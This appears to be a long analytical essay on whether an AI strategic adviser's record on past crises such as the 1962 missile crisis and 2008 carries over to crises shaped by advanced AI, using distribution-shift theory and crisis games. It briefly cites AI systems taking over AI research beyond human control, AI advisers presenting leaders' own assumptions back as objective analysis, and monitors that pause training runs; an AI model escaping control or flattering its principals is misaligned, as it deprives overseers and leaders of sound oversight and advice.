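# Does an AI adviser's success on past crises predict good advice in unprecedented crises involving advanced AI?

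## What could a good record on past crises tell a leader about an AI adviser?

An AI strategic adviser is an AI system that recommends courses of action to political or military leaders, who still make the decisions. A backtest is one way to evaluate such a system. Testers put the adviser in a past situation, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 or the financial crash of 2008, give it only the information that leaders had at the time, and score its advice. But the crises in which a government would most want help may be unlike the ones in the test. In an AI-shaped crisis, advanced AI is the cause, what the parties are competing for, a participant, or the main source of speed and uncertainty. For example, one state might threaten another's data centres to stop it from finishing a powerful new system. Whether success on past crises would carry over to a crisis like that is a question of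 transfer.

Early versions of such advisers already exist. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes Agent Network, a system the Pentagon launched in June 2026. It turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds and leaves the choice of targets to people. Richards and Arrington also report a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system took less than a minute to draw up plans that raters judged 97 percent viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. A vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution".

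That is planning work, which involves details such as fuel loads and force sizes. Advising on whether to go to war is a different job. Commentators have begun to discuss it, as in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* (Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected leaders in a crisis to make the final decision themselves and to use an AI assistant to argue against the preferred plan, offer unusual ideas and check that nobody had overlooked a major alternative.

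### Why look at the record at all?

A president mostly can't check an adviser's reasoning, and an AI adviser's own explanation helps only partly. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, points out that when a chatbot cites sources, there is no reason to believe those sources produced the answer. A reader can still check whether the sources support the answer, but a crisis may not leave time for this. Finding the advice persuasive is no better a guide to whether it is sound. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may present leaders' own assumptions back to them as objective analysis.

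A leader deciding whether to trust an AI adviser faces what philosophers call the novice/expert problem, which is how someone without expertise can tell which expert to trust. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) suggests that track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. In his example, only a specialist can predict today that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that they have some real method without knowing what it is. Goldman adds that novices can only occasionally get hold of a track record, but testing an AI adviser on past crises would produce one.

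Advice is harder to check than an eclipse prediction. Kennedy blockaded Cuba, so nobody saw what an air strike would have led to, and nobody can check directly whether the blockade was the better choice. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) list these unseen alternatives among the reasons foreign-policy advice is hard to score. They screened 79,954 records and found only 12 papers that evaluate AI on statecraft, seven of which used stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy.

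### One backtest, step by step

Assume throughout that the test is clean, meaning that the adviser has not simply remembered how each crisis ended.

The test opens on the morning of 16 October 1962, when Kennedy first met his advisers about the missiles. The testers build a packet from what was in the room:

- Photographs from a U-2 spy plane show sites for Soviet medium-range missiles in Cuba. General Maxwell Taylor's summary, in the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16*, records that the photographs could not settle whether any missile was ready to fire. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, saw no guards at the site and so doubted that it held nuclear warheads.
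- The United States has about fifteen missiles of its own in Turkey.
- Moscow stated in September that its military equipment in Cuba was purely defensive.
- McNamara expects the secret to hold for about a week.

The second and fourth items and the president's options come from the transcript of the meeting that the JFK Library publishes. The president could strike the missile bases alone or order a wider attack of several hundred sorties, which McNamara thought might cause two or three thousand Cuban casualties. He could add a blockade, or an invasion about a week after the first strike. Or he could warn allies and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and build up pressure. By the end of the meeting, Kennedy was saying that the United States would certainly take out the missiles.

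The packet leaves out whatever Washington did not know. The largest omission is the nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba that American intelligence never identified, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

Suppose the adviser recommends a blockade combined with a private offer. It estimates a 70 percent chance that Soviet ships will not force their way through the blockade, and a 40 percent chance that Khrushchev will agree within two weeks to remove the missiles. It adds that the most useful thing to find out is where the warheads are.

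The testers then give the adviser packets from later dates, and it can revise its advice after each one. On 19 October, McCone recorded in *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19* that the president had tentatively chosen a limited blockade, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly favoured a strike on all known installations. By the next day, the discussion included giving up American missiles in Turkey and Italy, according to the minutes published as JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026). *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) used this design on an unfolding crisis, giving AI models only the information that was public at each point. The method is limited because the packets can only follow what actually happened. An adviser that recommended an immediate strike on 16 October would still receive news from a world in which no strike occurred.

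### How to score the advice

The simplest score measures how closely an AI's choices match what leaders did. *From Script to Stage* (2025) had AI agents replay the Cuban missile crisis and measured how closely their moves resembled the historical ones. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) ran a simplified version of the crisis 60 times. About 93 percent of the runs ended in de-escalation, though the opening move matched history only about half the time. The score makes sense for these projects because both aimed to reproduce the crisis. It is a poor score for an adviser because it rewards copying Kennedy's decisions, even where they succeeded by luck. It also isn't clear which of his positions an adviser should match, since he leaned towards a strike on 16 October and announced a quarantine six days later.

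Forecasts are easier to score. *Soviet Reactions to Certain U.S. Courses of Action on Cuba*, an American intelligence estimate of 19 October reprinted by Teaching American History, predicted that the Soviets would not halt the deployment if Washington confronted Khrushchev and pressed for withdrawal. Smith wrote on 22 October, in *Memorandum from Acting Director of the Office of National Estimates Smith*, that he and his colleagues did not believe the Soviets would promise to withdraw the missiles. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October, so a scorer can mark Smith's forecast wrong. Smith also thought that the Soviets would probably not shoot down an American reconnaissance plane "for a time". They shot one down five days later, so the scorer has to decide whether five days is long enough to count the forecast as correct.

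The invented answer above includes numbers so that testers can measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated adviser gives 70 percent to each of a hundred different events, about seventy of them occur. Testers can't judge this from a single crisis, but they can from several hundred forecasts across many crises. Even then, no one can score the forecast that mattered most to the choice in 1962, which was what the Soviets would do after an air strike.

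That leaves expert judges, who grade the advice itself. The Army War College did something similar in a project called MilBench, where faculty panels gave commercial AI models the college's oral examination in strategy and failed none of them. Pozniak and Sania would have evaluators reward systems that point out trade-offs and preserve uncertainty. By that standard, the invented adviser earns credit for treating the warheads as the central unknown. McNamara saw it that way too. He told the meeting that he would strongly urge against an air attack if the United States saw a warhead on a site with a launcher able to fire it. The weakness of using judges is that they know how the crisis ended, even if the adviser doesn't.

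### The argument against transfer

Suppose an adviser does well by all of these measures, on dozens of crises. A sceptic can argue as follows:

1. The whole record comes from crises of older kinds.
2. AI-shaped crises differ from those in ways that change which advice is good.
3. Success where one kind of advice was good is little evidence of success where a different kind is good.
4. So the record says little about the adviser's worth in an AI-shaped crisis.

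Premise 1 is true more or less by definition. Premise 3 seems sound for an adviser that matches new cases to old ones and repeats what worked. It seems weaker for an adviser that reasons from the facts of the current case, because that method could give good answers in both past and unprecedented crises. A leader can't tell from a score alone which kind of adviser they have.

Most of the dispute is about premise 2. In machine learning, distribution shift means that the cases a system was trained or tested on differ from the cases people use it for. In the milder form, called covariate shift, known kinds of situation become more or less common while the right response to each stays the same. If the future holds more blockades and fewer bank runs, testers can give the blockades in the record more weight. In the more serious form, called concept shift, a situation looks the same as before but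 calls for a different response. Reweighting doesn't help then, because the responses that worked in the old cases are now wrong. The sceptic's argument depends on concept shift, so the sceptic has to point to features of AI-shaped crises, such as decisions at machine speed, that would produce it.

Human analysts have met the same problem. In September 1962 American intelligence considered but set aside the possibility that Moscow would put strategic missiles in Cuba. The CIA's *Revisiting Sherman Kent's Defense* quotes the reason, which was that such a move would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". The analysts were reasoning sensibly from past Soviet behavior, but nothing in that record indicated that it was about to stop applying.

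### Three replies

Defenders of the backtest can argue that the logic of bargaining and fear stays the same whatever the weapons. Much of the discussion on 16 October 1962 would fit almost any confrontation. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, relayed the view that Khrushchev wanted Americans to learn what it was like to live under nearby missiles, as the Soviets did. Robert Kennedy expected the Soviets to answer a strike on Cuba by threatening Turkey or Iran. None of this reasoning depends on 1962 technology, so an adviser that handles it well has learned something that applies beyond that crisis.

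In the same transcript, Rusk wanted to warn Khrushchev so that everybody would have a chance to back down. Douglas Dillon, the Treasury Secretary, wanted a quick strike. He argued that a public build-up would commit the Soviets to retaliate, while a sudden, limited blow might let them back off. Both men were applying the same principle, to leave the opponent a way out, but they reached opposite recommendations. To tell good advice from bad, a leader also needed to know particulars about warheads, control and Soviet intentions. Such particulars are what is most likely to differ in the next crisis.

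Every past crisis was new in some respect, so a backtest gives some evidence of how an adviser copes with novelty. But a high score on the Cuban missile crisis overstates how well an AI model handles situations that are new to it. The crisis was new to Kennedy's advisers. In a line quoted by the National Security Archive, Taylor warned Kennedy in November 1962 that there was "no experience factor" from which to estimate casualties if an invasion of Cuba met atomic weapons. A present-day model, even one with no memory of how the crisis ended, has learned from sixty years of writing on deterrence and nuclear bargaining, much of it prompted by that crisis. No comparable writing, informed by hindsight, exists yet for crises involving advanced AI.

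The third, more modest reply is that a weak record may still be better than no evidence. Leaders will pick advisers somehow, and the usual alternatives to a track record are worse than they look. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, writing for Project Syndicate, describes the sceptics' argument that the media reward pundits for pleasing audiences, so more famous pundits might even be less accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate advisers would be good in a crisis involving advanced AI, and that 80 percent of the good ones and 60 percent of the bad ones pass the backtest. A pass then raises the chance that an adviser is good from 50 to 57 percent, which is useful but far from a guarantee.

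This reply seems right, on two conditions. The first is that leaders give the record only the weight it deserves, and they may give it more. Barry and Wilcox, in War Room (2024), describe bringing an AI adviser into an Army War College seminar, at first hidden behind a laptop. By the third lesson the class was demanding to see it, and Barry and Wilcox concluded that demonstrated performance eases adoption. Leaders could easily mistake a seven-point gain in probability for proof. The second condition is that nobody has distorted the measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become a worse guide to what it stands for once people or systems optimise for it. If contracts depend on backtest scores, developers will train, select and adjust their advisers to score better on the backtest. In the example, more of the bad advisers would then pass, and once 80 percent of them did, a pass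 would carry no information.

### What exactly might carry over

People who disagree about whether an adviser's past success will carry over to new crises often have different claims in mind. The most ambitious claim is that an adviser that gave good advice in 80 percent of past crises will also do so in 80 percent of crises involving advanced AI. Almost any serious change in the kind of crisis would change that rate.

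A government choosing between two AI advisers only needs the backtest to rank them correctly. Suppose adviser A scores 80 on the backtest and adviser B scores 65, but in crises involving advanced AI they would score 50 and 40. Both do much worse, but A is still the better choice. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends comparing models in this way before governments deploy them. The ranking could reverse, however, if A led because it was better at finding the right precedent, since that advantage would disappear in a crisis without one.

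A leader might care most about a third thing, the absence of disastrous advice. This is hard to establish from a small number of past cases, even if future crises resemble them. An adviser that gives disastrous advice in one crisis out of seven would still get through twenty independent test cases without a disaster about 5 percent of the time, so twenty clean results cannot firmly rule out a rate that no government would accept. Pozniak and Sania note the lack of evaluations that focus on rare but catastrophic failures.

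A serious failure on a past crisis is much more informative than a perfect record. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes during the Cuban missile crisis, and that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the day might have done the same. In a fair test, an adviser would lose marks for ignoring hints of tactical weapons in Cuba, but not for failing to know they were there. An intelligence evaluation from the crisis, published by the State Department, mentions refugee reports of tactical missiles that no photograph had confirmed. An adviser that urged an immediate strike while the warheads were unaccounted for would have shown that it was willing to act despite a decisive unknown, and it's hard to see why it would be more careful in a less familiar crisis.

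## What must stay the same for a record to carry over?

An adviser's success rate can fall by almost half without any change in the adviser or in the right advice. Suppose that an AI strategic adviser recommends the right course in 85 percent of slow crises, which give leaders days to gather information, and in 35 percent of fast, opaque ones. If 90 percent of the crises in a backtest are slow, the adviser scores 80 percent:

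0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 35 = 80

Now suppose that 80 percent of future crises are fast. The same adviser will be right only 45 percent of the time:

0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 35 = 45

This is covariate shift, a change in the mix of cases. A move towards fast crises is plausible, at least in finance. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) used a game-theoretic model and found that AI makes financial crises faster and more severe.

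### Correcting for the mix

Testers weight each past case by the future share of its kind divided by the past share. Suppose the backtest contains 180 slow crises, of which the adviser got 153 right, and 20 fast ones, of which it got 7 right. If 20 percent of future crises are slow and 80 percent are fast, each slow case gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and each fast case gets 0.8/0.1, or 8. The weighted correct answers total 34 + 56 = 90 out of 200, or 45 percent.

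The correction can also change which adviser looks best. Suppose a rival is right in 70 percent of slow crises and 60 percent of fast ones. It loses the backtest by 80 to 69 but wins in the faster future by 62 to 45. So a government that only wants to rank the two advisers still has to consider the mix of slow and fast crises, though it doesn't need an exact forecast. In this example, the rival is better if more than about 38 percent of crises are fast, and a government might be confident that the share will be higher than that.

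Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, however. The 20 fast crises now carry 80 percent of the total weight, and 7 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 18 to 57 percent. The corrected score could therefore be anywhere from the low thirties to the low sixties. Real records contain fewer crises than this example. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) cites figures showing that a typical OECD country suffers a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43.

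### When the past has no counterpart

Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning every kind of future case also appears among the past cases. If a kind of crisis has never occurred, its weight can't be calculated, because that would require dividing by its past share, which is zero.

Suppose that 20 percent of future crises are slow, 50 percent are fast but otherwise familiar, and 30 percent are of a kind with no past counterpart. The slow crises contribute 17 points to the adviser's future score and the fast ones 17.5, for a total of 34.5. The unfamiliar kind contributes between 0 and 30, so the score lies between 34.5 and 64.5. Only an assumption about the unfamiliar kind can narrow that range, however many familiar past crises the adviser is tested on.

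In *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, King and Zeng (2007) fitted a straight line and a curve to the same simulated data. The two were almost indistinguishable within the range of the data, with little statistical reason to prefer either, but their predictions differed wildly outside it. King and Zeng also proved that the farther a question lies from the available data, the more its answer can depend on the choice of model. If past crises lasted between two days and a year, a tester could estimate how an adviser would do in a week-long crisis by filling a gap between known cases. An estimate for a five-minute crisis would depend mostly on which model the tester chose.

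King and Zeng's real example was an influential study by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis of UN peacebuilding after civil wars. For each of 122 wars, King and Zeng reversed the UN's decision on whether to intervene, left everything else alone, and checked how close the imagined case was to any real one. The imagined cases were far from the real ones. King and Zeng then let the effect of UN intervention vary with the length of the war, as they explain in a reply to critics, *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*. The altered model fitted the record about as well as the original but led to a different conclusion. Doyle and Sambanis argued that their original model fitted better. King and Zeng answered that Doyle and Sambanis had calculated fourteen measures of fit and reported the most favourable one.

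Whether AI-shaped crises overlap with past ones depends partly on how testers describe them. If the description includes "AI systems control some of the forces", every crisis with that feature falls outside the Cold War record, where it never appeared. But any crisis is unique if the description is detailed enough. The overlap that matters is in the features that affect which advice is right. If a feature never varied in the record, the record can't show whether it matters, so someone has to argue that from theory. The political scientist James Morrow made a similar argument in response to King and Zeng, who agreed but warned researchers not to mistake conclusions from theory for conclusions from history.

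### When the right answer changes

Concept shift, a change in which answer is right, can sharply lower an adviser's score even if the mix of cases stays the same. In the original mix, 90 percent of crises are slow. Suppose the adviser usually recommends waiting for better information in slow crises, but delay becomes more dangerous, so that in 30 of every 100 slow crises, waiting used to be right and is now wrong. If the adviser still recommends waiting, its score falls from 85 to 55 percent in slow crises, and from 80 to 53 percent overall. Reweighting would still give 80 percent, because the mix hasn't changed.

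A better adviser might notice that delay had become dangerous and change its recommendation, but only if the danger showed up somewhere in its briefing. The situation would then look different from past crises, and the difficulty would be the lack of a comparable case. It is worse when the briefing looks familiar but omits the fact that changes the answer.

### A limit on the damage

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put these problems into one inequality. It applies to choices between two answers, such as whether to strike or hold back. For any decision rule in a given class of rules:

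error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + D + λ

With finite samples there is also an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The error on old cases is what a backtest measures. For the adviser above it is 20 percent.

D measures how far the old and new sets of cases differ. It is the largest gap, across all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on old cases and how often they disagree on new ones. In the running example, two rules that agree in every slow crisis and disagree in every fast one would disagree in 10 percent of old cases and 80 percent of new ones, so D is 70 percentage points. Testers can estimate D without knowing the right answer to any case. One method is to train a classifier to tell descriptions of old situations from descriptions of new ones. The better it does, the larger the difference. But this requires a sample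 of new situations, and there won't be one before the first serious AI-shaped crisis. Testers would have to use scenarios invented by planners, and the estimate would be only as good as the scenarios.

λ is the lowest combined error that any single rule in the class could reach, adding its error on old cases to its error on new ones. It is small if one way of deciding works well in both eras. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on some people's email and then used for somebody else. One filter can serve everybody reasonably well because people mostly agree about what counts as spam. With crises, whether λ is small is more or less what the sceptic and the defender of backtests disagree about. Nobody can measure it in advance, because that would require the right answers to the new cases.

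Suppose, generously, that some rule errs in only 2 percent of old crises and 3 percent of new ones, so that λ is 5 points. The inequality then limits the adviser's error on new crises to at most 20 + 70 + 5 = 95 percent. Its actual error in the example is 55 percent, so the bound is correct but almost useless. The 95 percent is only an upper limit, so it does not predict that the adviser will fail. For a large AI model the bound is probably even weaker, because a class of rules rich enough to include such a model will likely contain some that separate old crises from new ones almost perfectly, which brings D close to its maximum of 100 points.

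Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method, however clever, can guarantee success without both a small D and a small λ, unless it has some right answers from the new cases. This is true even if the right answer to each individual case never changes. In one of their examples, adapted here to crises, past crises sit at the odd positions along a line and future ones at the even positions. Every past crisis calls for waiting and every future one calls for action. The same situation always calls for the same response, but that helps little because no situation recurs. The two sets lie so close together that D is tiny, yet an adviser that learned a single cut-off between waiting and acting from the past crises would recommend waiting everywhere and get nearly every future crisis wrong.

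The same paper gives pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, but reweighting greatly improves the results in one and badly damages them in the other. Mathematicians constructed these pairs as worst cases, and real crises are presumably less misleading. The pairs rule out a guarantee that an adviser will do well, but it still could.

### Which causes must be shared

Unlike the arguments so far, *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) starts from causes. It calls a causal effect transportable if researchers can work it out for a new population by combining experiments on the old population with observations of the new one. In its first example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, researchers can calculate the overall effect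 in New York by weighting the Los Angeles results to match New York's ages.

This is the reweighting described earlier in this section, but Pearl and Bareinboim ask what justifies the "if". They use a selection diagram, a chart with arrows from causes to effects. Researchers mark each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both. If researchers mark every variable, they have no shared mechanism to rely on, and the old experiments don't help.

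A blockade works if it makes the opposing leader fear a war, the fear leads to an order to turn back, and the ships obey. Suppose past cases suggest an 80 percent chance that the leader gives the order and a 95 percent chance that the ships then obey in time, so that the blockade works 76 percent of the time. In a future crisis, automated vessels might be harder to recall. An analyst would then mark the link between order and action as changed, but not the link between fear and order. If exercises show that automated vessels obey in time only half the time, the estimate falls to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The overall success rate of past blockades would be misleading, but the record of how frightened leaders act would still be useful.

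This depends on the analyst having marked the right links. Pearl and Bareinboim show how a stand-in can mislead. If researchers sort people by language skill because they have no data on age, the results for each skill level may not carry over, since people with the same skill can be of different ages in the two cities. Testers could make the same mistake by sorting crises by length, which is easy to look up, when it may be poor information that makes the adviser do worse. In the record, the short crises tend to be the ones with poor information. But a dispute about what a rival's AI system can do might last for months while information stays poor, and then the adviser's 85 percent in slow crises would be the wrong figure to use.

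Data alone often can't expose such a mistake, because different causal stories can fit the same statistics and call for different corrections. Pearl and Bareinboim also complain that researchers would rather list threats to a result than state the assumptions that would let it carry over. Listing threats looks more prudent because stated assumptions invite criticism. People debating AI advisers could easily do the same. It would be more useful for a defender of the backtest to say which causal links are supposed to hold, and for a sceptic to say which one fails.

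In finance, much can stay the same from one crisis to the next without being enough to determine what to do. In their 2023 paper, Danielsson and Uthemann trace every financial crisis to the same three weaknesses: heavy borrowing, a rush for safe assets under stress, and a system too opaque for its members to trust one another. But they add that the details of every crisis are unique. In 2008 a key channel was the packaging of subprime mortgages into complex securities, which the authorities understood only afterwards. Learning the three weaknesses would have given an adviser a correct general description of the 2008 crisis, but would not have directed it to those securities.

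Some changes are also harder for forecasters to adapt to than others. Özdemir, Gastinger and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting under Distribution Shifts*, generated artificial records of events among 2,500 actors and changed one mechanism at a time, about two-thirds of the way through. They weakened the tendency of past events to recur, changed a seasonal pattern, or reorganised half of the groups within which actors mostly dealt with each other. Seven forecasting methods, with only a few time steps after the change to learn from, had the most trouble with the reorganised groups. Simulated actors have no strategy, so this is weak evidence about diplomacy. If the result does carry over, a change in who works with whom would harm forecasts more than a change in when or how often events recur.

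### When people respond to the policy

A causal relation can also break because somebody acts on it. The economist Robert Lucas made the best-known version of this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, where he criticised the use of statistical models of the economy to choose between policies. He accepted that the models were good at short-term forecasting. But he argued that this success was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy, because people base their decisions on what they expect, and a new policy changes those expectations.

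His main target was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his model, a firm sees the price of its own product rise but can't tell whether demand for the product has grown or all prices are rising. When inflation is higher than firms expected, they partly mistake it for higher demand and produce more. Suppose output rises by half a percent for every point of unexpected inflation. As long as everyone expects 2 percent inflation, years with 4 percent will have 1 percent more output. A government might conclude that permanent inflation of 6 percent would keep output 2 percent higher. But once firms expect 6 percent, they no longer mistake it for demand, and the gain disappears. The old data were accurate, but they described firms that had not yet adjusted to the new policy.

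Danielsson and Uthemann apply the argument to financial crises. When authorities change how they handle crises, private firms respond differently to similar crises later. Suppose a backtest contains several banking panics that ended when governments quickly rescued failing banks. An adviser that recommends quick rescues rightly scores well. If the government then makes quick rescue its standing policy, banks have a reason to borrow more and hold less cash, and the next crisis may be too big for a rescue. The same could happen between states. An opponent who knows that Washington's adviser always recommends a blockade before a strike can plan how to use the days before the strike.

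This is a serious problem for backtests that rely on forecasts. Good forecasts of past events are some evidence that the adviser understands how the other side behaved under the policies leaders actually chose. They are much weaker evidence that it can predict what the other side will do once leaders start following its advice, which is the situation the government cares about.

Lucas thought his objection mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasts, so an adviser's predictions for the next few days of a crisis might hold up better than its advice on a new policy. He also saw some hope of predicting how people would respond to a policy change that the government had announced and they understood, but none of predicting how they would respond to a series of improvised decisions, which are mostly what leaders make in a crisis.

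### Can past change be projected forwards?

If conditions drift steadily, a system might be able to learn the direction of the drift and anticipate it. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea on ordinary machine-learning tasks. They trained models on data in the order it appeared and saved a version at each step. Using only what was available at that point, they then tried to build a version that would work well on later data. One method averaged the saved versions. Another measured how the model's parameters had been changing and moved them further in the same direction. They compared these methods with the simplest option, continuing to use the latest version.

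Performance clearly worsened over time. On news summarisation, a model trained once on old articles had 30 percent higher perplexity than one updated with recent articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. But none of the methods consistently beat the latest version. The table gives average accuracy on later data, in percent, for four of the tasks: guessing gender from American yearbook photographs, the topic of news headlines, the field of scientific papers from their titles, and land use from satellite images.

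| Method | Yearbook photos | Headlines | Paper titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| One model trained on all past data | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |
| Average of saved versions | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Trend projected forwards | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |

Projecting the trend did worst on all four. To see why, Madaan and colleagues returned to the news summaries and used later data to choose how far to project. The best distance was often short and sometimes negative, meaning the model would have done better by moving against its recent trend.

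The models in these tests were small, with at most 770 million parameters, and the changes were things like new vocabulary and new hairstyles. The methods also adjusted the models' parameters mechanically. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a much more capable system could read about an unfamiliar situation and reason its way to a good answer. The results do count against extrapolating from an adviser's scores on the crises of 1914, 1962 and 2008 to the next one. Madaan and colleagues point out that without some assumption about how the world changes, the future can differ from the past in any way. They conclude that progress depends on finding reasonable assumptions about that change rather than on new algorithms.

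## How would a crisis shaped by advanced AI differ from Cold War and financial crises?

People who argue that past crises are a poor guide to AI-shaped ones usually point to some of eight features. Most have a rough counterpart in 1962 or 2008, but neither crisis had all of them. The last column of the table shows whether each feature would likely change the mix of cases in a backtest, change the right answer, or leave little or no overlap between past and future cases.

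| Feature | 1962 | 2008 | AI-shaped crisis | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days | Days, sometimes a weekend | Possibly hours or minutes | Mix; overlap for the fastest cases |
| Irreversible steps | Attacking | Letting a bank fail | Attacking, and perhaps waiting | Right answer |
| What rivals can see | Launchers, but not all warheads | Little of each other's losses | Data centres, but not what the software can do | Right answer |
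| Who holds the decisive asset | Governments | Private banks | Private companies, while states compete for it | Overlap |
| Capabilities during the crisis | Grew on a fairly predictable schedule | Shrank as prices fell | May jump unpredictably | Right answer |
| Participants | People | People using models | People and AI agents | Overlap |
| Advisers' errors | Mostly separate | Often shared | Perhaps shared by rival states | Right answer |
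| Adviser's stake | Military services | Officials with ties to banks | An AI advising about AI | Overlap |

### Speed and irreversible steps

Kennedy had six days between his first meeting about the missiles and his announcement of the quarantine. Parts of the 2008 crisis moved faster. Rescue talks for the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed over a single weekend in September. The bank filed for bankruptcy that Monday, and the US government rescued the insurer AIG the next day.

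AI companies already set much shorter deadlines for dealing with their own models. OpenAI adopted new rules after pausing some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Under those rules, automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

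Pausing a training run is a much smaller decision than Kennedy's because it delays a company and costs it money but risks no lives. But a confrontation between states could move quickly if AI systems ran their weapons or networks. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that even current systems could speed up escalation and flood leaders with information. An AI adviser might then be able to follow events that the leader could not.

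If future crises are only somewhat faster, testers can give more weight to the fast cases in the record. But a crisis that is over in ten minutes leaves the leader no time to ask for advice. Useful advice would concern rules set beforehand, such as which systems may fire without approval. A backtest in which the adviser gets a packet of information for each day of a crisis doesn't test advice about such rules.

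Speed also changes what an adviser should recommend when it is unsure. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, doubt about the warheads was a reason to hold off on an air strike, whereas under OpenAI's rules, doubt about an alarm is a reason to pause the training run. Both follow the principle of taking the step that is easier to reverse. An adviser that had learned only to wait when unsure would do well on the missile crisis but would wrongly let the training run continue.

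Some crises shaped by advanced AI might offer leaders no reversible step. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI systems taking over AI research and improving so quickly that people might get only one chance to keep control of the process. The first state to succeed might also gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. Kennedy kept most of his options while he delayed, although more missiles became ready as the days passed. A leader who waits while a rival completes such a system might have no options left. Nobody knows whether an AI lead would last, but leaders who expect it to last would have a strong reason to strike early. If they are correct, delay could be the wrong choice in a situation that otherwise resembles 1962.

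### What each side can see

American photographs let analysts count Soviet launchers in October 1962 and estimate when they would be ready. After Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, the United States could watch them leave by ship. In 2008 banks could not tell which other banks were close to failure, and many stopped lending to one another.

An AI crisis looks more like 2008 in this respect. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what the software inside can do, and someone can copy that software and run it elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it hard to observe each other's progress reliably. Khrushchev's promise was valuable partly because Washington could check it. A rival's promise to stop training a model would be much harder to check, so an adviser that recommended a similar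 bargain because it worked in 1962 might be giving bad advice.

The closest thing to an experiment on this question is a pair of crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023 and described in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, which had a treaty with small Orange State. Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival of Green, had a territorial dispute with Orange.

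CSIS randomly split the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group learned the extent of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had them but not how much it relied on them. The games therefore varied what players knew about Purple's AI, not how good it was.

Purple followed a script that escalated the conflict regardless of what the players did. The first round was a standoff, in which players chose three responses from a menu of 24. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at Orange and killed four of Green's military advisers. In the third, it attacked Green's satellites, radars, airfields and ports with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones.

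Most results did not differ significantly between the groups. Players in both groups combined diplomatic, economic, informational and military responses in the first round, and later gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. The groups also did not differ significantly in which part of Purple's military network they chose to attack.

The exception was the third round, when players who didn't know the extent of Purple's AI chose significantly more aggressive conventional strikes, arguing that a heavy blow might stop the war from growing. There was a hint of this in the first round, when about 60 percent of the uninformed group's responses were of medium strength, meant to probe the rival, compared with 36 percent of the informed group's. The informed group chose the mildest responses more than twice as often as the uninformed group.

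CSIS concludes that AI will "augment but not fundamentally change strategy", but its games only weakly support such a broad claim. Every player faced a rival that used AI, so there was no comparison group facing a rival without it. With 29 players, a real difference could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. One significant result among several tests could also be chance. Players talked within their groups, so their choices were not fully independent. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players and more levels of AI capability, and that experts may not see change coming.

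Still, the third-round result is plausible. If leaders act more aggressively when they can't tell what a rival's AI can do, an AI strategic adviser that learned about opponents from standoffs where capabilities were easier to observe would underestimate how aggressively opponents might respond.

### Companies in the middle

In 1962 the missiles belonged to governments, and the officers in charge of them were supposed to follow orders. In 2008 private banks held the assets that mattered, and American officials spent the weekend before Lehman Brothers failed trying to persuade other banks to help rescue it. The officials had much less control over those banks than Kennedy had over his navy.

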